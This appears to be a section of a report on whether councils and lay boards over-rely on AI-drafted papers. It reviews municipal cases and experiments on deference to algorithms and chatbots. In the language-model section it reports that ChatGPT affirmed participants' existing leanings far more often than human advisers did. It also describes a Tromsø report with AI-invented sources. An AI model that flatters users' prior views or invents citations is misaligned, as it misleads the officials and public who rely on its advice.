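Kingsland may be unusual. Two public broadcasters requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State, and most of what they received was mundane, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Staff debugged code, formatted spreadsheets, summarised meeting notes and softened the tone of emails. But those requests covered all uses of ChatGPT, while Hsieh was looking for laws, and neither search measured the share of council papers that AI drafts.

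### Porto Alegre and Tromsø

In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that he presented the text to the council without changing it or telling his colleagues where it came from. All 36 members approved it, and the mayor signed it. Rosário then revealed its origin himself, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

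The councillors did not notice that AI had written the bill, but their job was to judge whether it was a good law, and none of these reports describes a flaw in it. Rosário had also made the main policy choice in the prompt. Porto Alegre therefore shows how easily AI text can pass through a council unnoticed, but it is very weak evidence that the council checked the bill badly.

A real error occurred in Tromsø, in northern Norway. On 18 February 2025 the municipality's chief executive put a proposal and a background report out for consultation. The proposal would have closed several schools and kindergartens, as NRK's *Proposes closing down several kindergartens and schools in Tromsø* (2025) reported. Readers had reason to think the work was thorough, because Tromsø kommune (2025) described it as based on research, other municipalities' experience and extensive analysis of local conditions.

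In March the local newspaper iTromsø (2026) revealed that the report cited sources that did not exist. The municipality confirmed this and admitted using AI, according to *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune*, by the accounting firm PwC. Journalists at iTromsø then built an AI detector, which classed central parts of the report as generic AI text with no local analysis. Such detectors make mistakes, but the newspaper later won access to several hundred pages of chat logs, which showed that officials had poor control over how they used ChatGPT.

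The municipality halted the consultation, and the education director left the post, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*. The false references were in the research chapter, so other parts of the proposal could still be right, including its claim that the buildings were only 46% full in outlying districts, compared with 71% in town. But a reader who finds an invented source has good reason to check the rest.

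The error was discovered during the consultation, so the Tromsø case shows only that officials were ready to present false evidence to councillors, not that councillors accepted it.

### Consultants' reports

In a consultant's report, members see a well-known firm's name, a summary and some headline figures. The council's own officials did not do the analysis, so they may be unable to answer questions about it. The consultant usually keeps the spreadsheets and prompts, which makes it hard for anyone at the council to trace a figure to its source.

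In August 2025 the chief executive of Wellington City Council, in New Zealand, commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the council's processes and spending. The report cost NZ$435,000 and came out that November. According to RNZ (2025), it estimated that the council had 330 too many staff, based on the number of employees per 1,000 households, and that cutting them would save $33.9 million.

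On the day of publication, the public-sector union called the report a flimsy PowerPoint presentation and pointed to fine print warning readers not to rely on it for decisions (PSA, 2025). The chief executive was also cautious, saying the council's job was to "test and consider Deloitte's views" (Inside Government, *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report*, 2025). The mayor, Andrew Little, seems at first to have accepted the findings as a sign that the organisation needed a new direction.

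By September 2026 Little, the mayor, took a very different view, complaining in a radio interview that AI had written large parts of the report. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, adds that Deloitte had double-counted by adding vacant roles to current employees, and had used three-year-old employment data. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, says the report overstated staffing costs by at least $21.5 million, but this figure comes from a little-known AI news site and needs confirmation. Cross also quotes Deloitte, which confirmed only that it uses "AI-enabled tools" among others in its work.

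That does not show that AI caused the errors. People were double-counting vacancies long before chatbots existed, and a hurried consultant could have made the same mistake in a spreadsheet. The Wellington case is therefore only weak evidence about AI, though it is good evidence that an expensive report can be wrong about something basic.

A councillor could have checked the figure for the proposed job cuts without knowing anything about AI. RNZ reports that the cut was 18.5% of employees. If that is 330 jobs, the total is about 1,780 (330 ÷ 0.185). The councillor could have asked the payroll office how many people the council employed and whether Deloitte's total included empty posts. Wellington's councillors also have professional staff to ask, which most part-time bodies lack.

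### Vendors' scores and alerts

Software can also rank or flag things for a board. Transformer lists ranking contract bids among the jobs that governments now give to AI, and says outsiders mostly don't know who reviews the results. None of the four cases here involves a tool like this, so the two examples below are invented.

A council might use a vendor's tool to score bids for a new playground. Bid A gets 90 out of 100 for price and 66 for quality, and Bid B gets 70 for price and 90 for quality. The tool weights price at 60% and quality at 40%, so A wins by 80.4 to 78. With equal weights, B would win by 80 to 78. The council members see only that A came first. Voters elect councils to make choices such as how much quality should matter compared with price, but here the vendor made that choice when it set the weights.

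When an AI output arrives as an alert, members see only the cases the tool flagged. Suppose a school district has 600 pupils, of whom 30 will drop out without help. The vendor's tool flags 24 of those 30 and wrongly flags 57 of the other 570. The superintendent tells the board that the system has identified 81 pupils at risk. Only 24 of the 81, or about 30%, are at risk, and the board's papers don't mention the six pupils the tool missed. The board could ask how many of last year's dropouts the tool had flagged, but it would get an answer only if someone had kept the records.

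Members may well know that software produced a score, so they could show automation bias in the full sense. A score may also give them less to check than a staff draft such as an ordinance, which contains the rules they are voting on. A score of 78 doesn't include the reasons for it.

### Members' own summaries

A member might paste the meeting packet into a chatbot and read the summary instead of the original papers. The member knows that AI wrote the summary, but colleagues don't see it, so they can't point out if it leaves out an important objection.

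OnBoard, a company that sells software for running board meetings, surveyed 531 directors for its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), which closed on 1 June 2026. It found that 92% had used AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 69% the year before. Of those who had used AI, 54% used it to summarise board papers and other documents, which is about half of all the directors surveyed (0.92 × 0.54).

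These figures are probably too high for boards in general, because people who answer a software company's survey are likely to be keener on software than those who ignore it. OnBoard also has a commercial interest in the results. The report argues that boards need a secure AI system, which is the kind of product OnBoard sells.

*How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. Most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all, and nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled or standardised AI for board work.

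The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. OnBoard's directors reported what they did themselves, while Deloitte's respondents answered for their companies, and a company could easily not know that a director uses ChatGPT at home. OnBoard's figures fit this explanation, since 60% of the directors it surveyed sat on boards with no formal AI policy. If this explanation is right, a chair or clerk can't conclude that members read the papers themselves just because nobody has mentioned a chatbot.

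We can't learn much about parish councils from either survey. Just over half of the public companies in Deloitte's survey were worth more than $10 billion. OnBoard's survey did include nonprofits, and the most common use of AI among their directors was writing or tidying minutes, at 71%. OnBoard explains that on many small nonprofit boards one person may be director, administrator and executive at once. That person may be using AI both to produce the board's papers and to read them.

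OnBoard also asked how AI had harmed boards. Respondents most often cited data privacy and confidentiality (38%), while only 14% mentioned inconsistent or unreliable output. The output may nearly always have been good, but readers can easily miss omissions in a summary, so we'd expect few complaints either way.

Several members may also miss the same thing. If each member of a seven-person board has an even chance of relying on a chatbot summary, there is about a 94% chance that at least two will. ChatGPT was the most popular tool in OnBoard's survey, at 58%, so two members could easily be reading similar summaries with the same omission.

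The first and last routes can combine. If an official generates a report in three minutes and skims it, and a member has a chatbot condense it to half a page, the council can adopt a text that no human has read closely.

### Who found the errors, and could members have found them?

In Kingsland and Tromsø, outsiders or specialists found the errors. Members would not have needed technical training to find any of those listed here.

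| Case | Error | Who found it | What a member could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsland | No public hearing | Apparently a river conservation group | Ask whether the law required one |
| Kingsland | A zone that the city doesn't have | Hsieh reported it; staff may have noticed earlier | Look at the city's list of zones |
| Kingsland | An annual fee that should be a one-off | The water superintendent, when Hsieh asked | Ask the superintendent before the vote |
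| Tromsø | Sources that don't exist | iTromsø | Look up some of the references |
| Wellington | Vacant jobs counted as staff | Unclear; it came out after publication | Compare the total with the payroll |

Looking up references is a particularly easy check. If 5 of a report's 20 references are false, a member who looks up 5 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one false one.

The table makes checking look easier than it is, because it lists only errors that someone found, and errors that are hard to find are less likely to reach a newspaper. Members also have to check without knowing where the mistake is. Asking the water superintendent about one fee takes five minutes, but a member who hadn't heard about the fee would have had to ask about every number in the package and in every other agenda item.

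We also don't know how many AI-drafted papers contained no errors. Hsieh, iTromsø and Wellington's critics all looked for problems or wrote about them after they appeared. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate an error rate for AI drafts, or to show that AI drafts are worse than the ones officials used to write themselves.

### Deferring to staff or to AI?

Nobody had told Kingsland's council that AI wrote the ordinance, so its members were deferring to their city manager, as councils generally do. The case is evidence of weak checking, but it does not by itself show that the council had automation bias.

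Spell did know he was using ChatGPT. He accepted its offers within seconds and could not explain some of the terms in a resolution that the council then adopted. That looks much more like automation bias, since he seems to have used the output instead of finding out what the city needed. But he is one full-time official with too much to do, and without ChatGPT he might have copied DeKalb's rules just as uncritically.

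Warning council members that chatbots make mistakes is of little use if they don't know which papers a chatbot wrote. Rules requiring officials to disclose AI use could fix that, but members would still have to find time to check the papers.

Disclosure might make members too suspicious. In September 2026 two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued over AI before a meeting, and one said that AI tools had fully or partly drafted items on the agenda, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). Rosário kept quiet in Porto Alegre because he expected a similar reaction. In an Associated Press interview quoted in Slashdot's *Brazilian City Enacts an Ordinance That Was Secretly Written By ChatGPT*, he predicted that his bill would never have reached a vote if he had revealed its origin. His prediction was never tested, but if he was right, his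 colleagues would have rejected a bill because AI wrote it, even though they unanimously approved its contents. That would be closer to under-reliance than to automation bias.

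## Do lay decision-makers follow a machine more readily than a human adviser?

Lay decision-makers probably don't follow a machine more readily than a human adviser, judging by the experiment that comes closest to a lay board. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Dutch citizens acting as school board members followed a score from an algorithm about as often as the same score from human consultants. But hardly anyone followed it in either case, while real planning committees follow their human officials around nine times in ten. For a small council, this difference between the experiment and real committees matters more than the difference between machine and human advisers.

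### The school board experiment

Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents and require no particular professional qualification, so ordinary citizens are realistic participants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

In the experiment, a school has hired three teachers for a trial year and can keep only two. Each participant saw a table with a human resources officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 for the teacher's predicted performance. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The scores were 4, 6 and 8.

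The teacher with the 4 never had the negative evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the written evidence. The researchers told a random half of the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

In study 1, run in February 2020 with 605 participants, 11.5% of the algorithm group followed the algorithm and let go the teacher with the lowest score, while 11.9% of the consultant group followed the consultants and did the same. About four in five participants in each group instead let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The odds of following the algorithm were 0.130 and the odds of following the consultants were 0.135, an odds ratio of 0.96. A ratio of 1 would mean that the source made no difference.

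Study 2 repeated the comparison a month later with 904 new participants and again found no significant difference. Over both studies, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants. The 95% confidence interval for the combined odds ratio is 0.77 to 1.48, which rules out a large preference for the algorithm but not a modest one. If the true rate for consultants is 10.5%, the rate for the algorithm could be from about 8% to 15%.

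The score had little influence on participants' choices, whoever produced it. In study 1's algorithm group, 11.5% "followed" the algorithm, and almost as many (11.2%) let go the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of the 11.5% may therefore have been choosing carelessly, or for reasons unrelated to the score. If so few people follow a piece of advice, labelling it as human or algorithmic can't make much difference.

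### Selective adherence and the benefits scandal

Study 2 also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the teacher go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch name (odds ratio 1.50).

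This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The confidence interval includes 1, and the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers planned in advance because they expected an effect in that direction. When they excluded participants who had not read the task properly, the gap narrowed to 9.5% versus 7%.

There was no sign that an algorithm makes this kind of prejudice worse. The Moroccan name raised the rate from 10.6% to 11.6% when the score came from the algorithm, and from 6.2% to 12.9% when it came from consultants. The increase was smaller with the algorithm, though that difference could be chance. The researchers had predicted a larger increase, because they expected people to use a seemingly neutral machine as cover for their own bias.

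The participants in Study 3 were 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who did the task in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected benefit claims for checking with an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then checked the selected claims by hand and wrongly accused many families of fraud. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

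The civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants (4.8% versus 8.6%). They were also less likely to let the low-scoring teacher go if she had a Moroccan name.

| Study | Comparison | Followed the score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, citizens | Algorithm v consultants | 11.5% v 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 2, citizens | Algorithm v consultants | 10.8% v 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
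| 3, civil servants | Algorithm v consultants | 4.8% v 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |
| 2, citizens | Moroccan v Dutch name | 12.3% v 8.6% | 1.50 (0.95–2.40) |
| 3, civil servants | Moroccan v Dutch name | 5.0% v 8.3% | 0.57 (0.35–0.91) |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains the civil servants' answers. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who did not know that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small and not statistically significant (6.9% against 8.8%). But the civil servants belonged to a panel linked to the government, so they may also have wanted to look fair. They also differed from the citizens in training and age, and a single survey isn't enough to separate these causes.

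### What the experiment leaves out

In all three studies, the contrary evidence was in the same table as the score, so participants did not have to look for it. A council member reading an AI-drafted report may have to open another document or call someone, as Kingsland's members would have had to do to discover that the water fee was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow incorrect automated advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The teacher experiment provides some evidence about trust in the system's judgement, but very little about overlooked signs of error.

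Participants were also in no hurry. In studies 1 and 2, the researchers excluded anyone who finished the questionnaire in under three minutes or failed an attention check, which probably removed the people most like a councillor skimming a long agenda late at night. Each participant made one decision alone, with no chance to get used to a tool that is nearly always right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this may be why their results differ from those in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day. They warn that deference could grow as public officials gain experience with AI.

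The experiment does not measure over-reliance either, because nobody knows which teacher was the worst. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate, but nothing about how accurate the written evaluations were. Someone who took the 95% at face value could sensibly have followed the score, in which case the large majority who rejected it were under-relying on it. But it's equally reasonable to distrust a single digit that contradicts a colleague's detailed account. The relevant result is the comparison between the algorithm and the consultants, which doesn't depend on who was right.

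The form of the advice may matter too. The participants gave more weight to a person's prose than to a machine's bare number. When a chatbot drafts a staff report, the AI output is also prose, and it may be the only account of the matter that members read.

### Appreciation and aversion

Other researchers have found that people favour advice from algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". For predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, participants in Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022) trusted an algorithm more than human experts, even after learning that it did no better than lay people.

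Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described the opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion". People who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made similar ones.

These findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them quickly after a visible failure. Logg's participants were making numerical estimates and had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas the Dutch civil servants had just seen an algorithm help to bring down their government. If so, a part-time body could be too trusting for years, because it rarely checks closely enough to find an error, and then become too suspicious after one embarrassing case. No experiment discussed here followed a board long enough to test this.

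The evidence from real decisions is also mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Stevenson of criminal courts in Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made judges consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Releases rose at once, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years as judges followed the scores less and less. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and override a similar one for a black defendant. Lay people showed much the same pattern in experiments by Green and Chen in 2019.

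So selective adherence has support beyond the one fragile result from the Netherlands. But neither Stevenson nor Green and Chen tested whether people respond differently when the same score comes from a human expert. Judges might have treated a probation officer's assessment just as selectively.

### Tests with language models

Unlike a score, a chatbot can argue with its user. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether this gives it more influence than a person. They entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some with another participant, and some decided without advice.

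Participants much preferred ChatGPT as an adviser. They rated it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human adviser, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often.

People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the true gap between ChatGPT and human advice could still be nearly £8.

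Maier and colleagues offer an explanation that limits what a council can conclude from this result. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90, so the two groups would have given nearly the same amount even if every participant had obeyed their adviser. A study that gives both groups the same advice can show which adviser people follow more readily only if that advice differs from what they would have chosen anyway.

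ChatGPT also affirmed what the participant was inclined to do more often than the human advisers did (87% of conversations compared with 47%, by Maier and colleagues' coding). Participants who thought their adviser agreed with them also rated the adviser as less manipulative. A councillor who asks a chatbot whether to support a scheme they already like could therefore become more confident without learning anything against it. They would be using the chatbot to confirm a prior belief more than deferring to it.

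In other recent work, neither source has a consistent advantage. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and others in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether AI or a human had written it. They also cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that people in economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants' beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they followed its wrong advice on an identification task. Surveying council members about their attitudes to AI may therefore reveal little about how they will vote.

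The donation experiment suggests that people can trust a chatbot more than a person without following it more. But its participants were online volunteers deciding about their own money, without a meeting packet, colleagues or any duty to the public. None of these recent experiments gave elected members or trustees the same recommendation from a chatbot and from a clerk, so we don't know whether the finding holds when they consider a draft budget.

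### How often committees follow their officials

Real committees leave better records of how they treat human advice. In planning, auditors can count how often elected members vote against the professional officer's recommendation.

The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Planning in Northern Ireland* covers all 11 councils from April 2018 to March 2020. Their planning committees made 2,144 decisions and went against the officer's recommendation in 252 of them, or just under 12%. The rate ranged from 2% in two councils to 31% in another.

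Members in Wales overturned a slightly lower share of recommendations, 8.6% in 2017–18, according to Audit Wales' *Planning in Wales* (2019). Some authorities overturned none, and one overturned 60%.

The rate at which planning committees go against their officers can also change quickly. Causeway Coast and Glens Borough Council's *Planning Monitoring Framework Annual Report 2021/22* (2023) gives a Northern Ireland average of 15.8%. That council's own committee went against its officers in 24 of its 73 decisions (32.9%).

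These rates cover only the applications that reach a committee. Officers in Northern Ireland decided 91% of applications themselves during the audit period, so members overrode them in about 1% of all applications (0.09 × 0.12). In England, committees make 4% of planning decisions, according to a ministerial statement posted by Parallel Parliament (2026). Committees mostly see large or disputed applications, where we would expect more disagreement than in routine ones.

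Planning is also unusually well scrutinised. Applicants and neighbours who object can write to councillors before the vote, whereas a charity's insurance renewal attracts no such attention. The adoption rate for ordinary business on a small board could easily be higher than 88%, but these audits don't cover it.

About 11% of the citizens in the Dutch experiment followed the score, while Northern Ireland's committees followed 88% of recommendations. These rates can't be compared directly as measures of deference. In the experiment, the evidence always contradicted the advice, whereas an officer's report usually contains both the evidence and the recommendation, written by the same person to fit together. Members who read only that report will rarely find a reason in it to disagree.

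### Why members agree with staff

A high adoption rate doesn't tell us how much influence the officials had, because members might have reached the same answer without them. Suppose members would have agreed with the officer unaided in a share *a* of cases, and that they never abandon a view the officer shares. If they adopt a share *r* of recommendations, the share of their disagreements in which they gave way is

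(*r* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

Wales's overall adoption rate was 91.4%. If members would have agreed unaided in 90% of cases, they gave way in only 14% of their disagreements, but if they would have agreed unaided in 70% of cases, they gave way in 71%. Nobody records how often members would have agreed unaided, so the adoption rate can't show whether the committee was independent or very compliant.

One possible reason councillors follow officers' advice at a high rate is that the advice is good. Local Government Lawyer's *Two thirds of appeals succeed where councillors go against officer recommendation* reports a consultancy's research on applicants' appeals against decisions that overrode officers' advice. As a rough comparison, the Causeway Coast and Glens report puts the average success rate for all appeals against refusals in Northern Ireland at about 30% in 2021/22. The planning systems differ,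 but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the overridden officers were right.

Appeals test only some overrides. Applicants appeal only against refusals, and only when they think they can win. In Northern Ireland, 228 of the 252 overrides granted permission that the officer wanted to refuse, and objectors there cannot appeal against a grant. Appeals could therefore have tested at most 24 of the overrides, and they cannot show whether the other 228 were worse decisions or sensible exceptions to a rigid policy.

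Much of the disagreement may also have happened before the vote. UNC Charlotte Urban Institute's *When developers ask for a zoning change, Charlotte usually says yes* reports that the city council in Charlotte, North Carolina, rejected only 27 of more than 1,200 rezoning requests over a decade. Applicants withdrew another 115, some presumably because they expected to lose. Before a meeting, officials can also ask for changes to a plan, or drop a proposal that members have told them they won't support.

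The remaining explanation is weak scrutiny, which is hard to detect from votes alone. The Northern Ireland auditors read a sample of minutes and found that committees did not consistently record why they had gone against an officer. No council they spoke to had formally reviewed how its past decisions turned out, although official guidance recommends doing so annually. Without those records, a committee can't tell whether it had good reason to agree.

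Disagreeing with an adviser doesn't prove that a committee scrutinised the advice either. Almost 40% of the Northern Ireland overrides concerned single houses in the countryside, and in every one the committee approved a house that the officer wanted to refuse. Members may have known the land and the family's needs better than the officer, or they may have been doing a favour for a constituent. The auditors called for immediate action on some councils' high override rates and warned of a risk of irregularity and possible fraud.

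A council can check how often it follows advice by keeping a list of recommendations, decisions and reasons. Boston's Planning Department, which wrote 267 recommendations in one six-month period of 2025, regularly publishes reports comparing its recommendations with the city zoning board's decisions. A parish clerk could do the same for 20 items a month in a spreadsheet. An extra column recording whether AI drafted each recommendation would make the list more useful.

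That column matters because members may accept an AI-drafted recommendation as readily as one from officials who visited sites and negotiated for months, even when nobody did that work for the AI draft.

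## Do lack of expertise and lack of time make people accept more wrong AI advice?

In most experiments that compare novices with experts, novices accept more wrong AI advice, although experts also accept plenty of it. The effect of lack of time is less clear. Researchers have given people ten seconds to judge an image, whereas a councillor with a 200-page packet and twelve hours a month may not have time to open every paper.

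Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now outdated. Before 2025, researchers typically tested a score or label from a small statistical model that could not write a report or answer a question. The results still show how people treat advice from a machine, but current advice is often far better and comes with fluent reasons. Both differences could change how often people accept wrong advice.

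### Lay people with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would commit a crime or miss a court date if a judge released them before trial. A random group also saw a risk score from a machine-learning model. The researchers knew what the defendants had actually done, so they could mark every answer:

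mark = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A participant who put the risk at 70% gets 0.91 if the defendant broke the terms and 0.51 if not.

Participants averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone averaged 0.807. They therefore gained only about three-fifths of what they would have gained by copying the score. They gave it an average weight of 0.61, which was more than they gave their own judgement but still too little. Of the 156 people who described their method, the ten who followed the score completely did best.

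These lay people relied heavily on the score, yet their main fault was still relying on it too little. They could still be poor at resisting wrong advice, because that requires knowing when the score is wrong, and they apparently didn't. Their opinion of the score's accuracy was unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants, and the more confident participants did slightly worse.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, ran a similar experiment with 531 people. Participants judged their own accuracy correctly only while they were being told what had happened to each offender. Councils rarely get such feedback, as the audit of Northern Ireland's planning committees found.

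Fogliato and colleagues also tested for anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. About half the participants saw the score and the offender's profile together. The rest recorded their own estimate first, then saw the score and could revise. Anchoring should have left the first group closer to the score, but their final estimates differed from it by an average of 16.1 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for the second group.

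This is evidence against the idea that lay people can't move away from a machine's number once they have seen it. They still gave the score some weight, since those who could revise moved 37% of the way towards it on average.

When these participants predicted, yes or no, whether police would rearrest the offender, they were right about 57.5% of the time, even though they could see the score. The score alone was right about 66% of the time. Police rearrested 42% of the offenders, so answering "no" every time would have been right in about 58% of cases.

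The two experiments had different results on selective adherence. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, Green and Chen's participants gave it more weight for black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it.

### Why paid participants are a poor stand-in for board members

About 900 of the 1,438 people who started Fogliato and colleagues' survey were turned away because they failed an attention check, a sentence in the profile that gave away the answer. As in the Dutch school board experiment, the results therefore describe the more careful participants. Even they spent a median of only ten seconds on each case, and they could earn at most $6.50.

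Board members also have to answer for their decisions, which could make them defer to AI less or more. A trustee who expects questions from a donor may check a figure more carefully, or may accept the recommendation because "we followed the advice" is the easiest answer to give.

Members also have more to draw on than the online participants, who had one paragraph about a stranger and nobody to ask. A councillor, for example, may have driven past the site every day for twenty years, and can ring the clerk with questions.

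The participants also differed from boards in that they made predictions rather than decisions. Fogliato and colleagues use Pennsylvania court records to show how much the two can differ. Judges jailed 68% of people with felony drug charges and 21% of those with lesser drug charges, although the two groups' re-arrest rates were almost the same (47% and 45%). The judges were presumably responding to the seriousness of the offence, which a prediction of re-arrest leaves out. Likewise, a school board that keeps a small school open despite an AI forecast of its costs may accept the forecast but care more about something else.

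For these reasons, the online experiments are weak evidence about how often a board would accept wrong advice. They are better evidence that untrained people struggle to tell when a score is wrong, because being more accountable wouldn't by itself give anyone that skill.

### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

The cleanest comparisons of novices and experts come from medicine, where researchers can give both groups the same images and the same wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical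 reasoning, notes that the researchers had simulated it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. The last two columns of the table show how often readers rated those scans unremarkable.

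| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the mammography suggestions were right, and their differences showed only when the suggestions were wrong. If an AI made few mistakes, a council could therefore use an inexperienced reviewer for years and see no difference from an expert.

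The very experienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating on about 55% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, compared with about 80% for the least experienced. These figures are upper limits on over-reliance because nobody rated the images unaided, and some may have been hard enough to get wrong without any suggestion. In the aneurysm experiment, the very experienced readers weren't swayed at all, but each percentage there comes from only 30 readings.

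Experts can also miss things because an AI tool didn't flag them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers reviewed 60 cases alone, then reviewed the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

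Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at those cases slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Fixations fell by only about 6% while detection fell by almost half, so complacency about where to look probably explains only part of the drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't flagged it.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates from a large language model. In 19.4% of the cases they still classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. So people can understand the evidence and still act on bad advice. Similarly, a board member might correctly read a consultation as hostile and still vote for the recommendation.

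Reviewers worry that fluent text makes people more likely to accept errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

Lay members have less relevant training than even the least experienced radiologists, so we might expect a lay board to do worse than the first row of the table at catching an error that takes training to see, such as one in a drainage calculation. We have much less reason to expect this for the wrong water fee in Kingsland, which a member could have found by phoning the water superintendent. The medical experiments cover only errors that a person has to find by looking at an image.

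### Experts who changed their minds more often

One experiment seems to point the other way. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prison service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. The study had 541 paid online participants and a second group of 68 students and professionals, including data scientists and "domain experts", who worked in the justice system or studied criminology. Participants estimated the chance that each of 11 former prisoners would commit another violent crime. All except a control group then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

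The domain experts, who knew the most about prisoners, revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for the online participants and 13% for the data scientists. Changing an estimate does not necessarily mean deferring too much, so these rates don't show which group over-relied on the advice.

But the revisions mostly helped. Portela and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a participant would rate a random reoffender as riskier than a random non-reoffender, so guessing gives 0.5. The students and professionals averaged about 0.64 before they saw the algorithm's estimate and 0.71 afterwards, and remained more accurate than the online participants. Their first estimates had also generally been further from the algorithm's than the online participants' were, so they had more room to revise toward it.

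The revision rate covers good and bad advice together, so it doesn't measure over-reliance. The groups were also small, with only 25 data scientists. The experiment does show that experts can be more willing than lay people to take advice, and can be right to do so. So a council member who often changes their mind after reading an AI analysis isn't necessarily deferring too much.

### Knowing the subject and knowing about AI

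In Portela and colleagues' study, data scientists, who understood algorithms, used the same advice very differently from domain experts, who understood prisoners. A lay member may lack either kind of knowledge or both.

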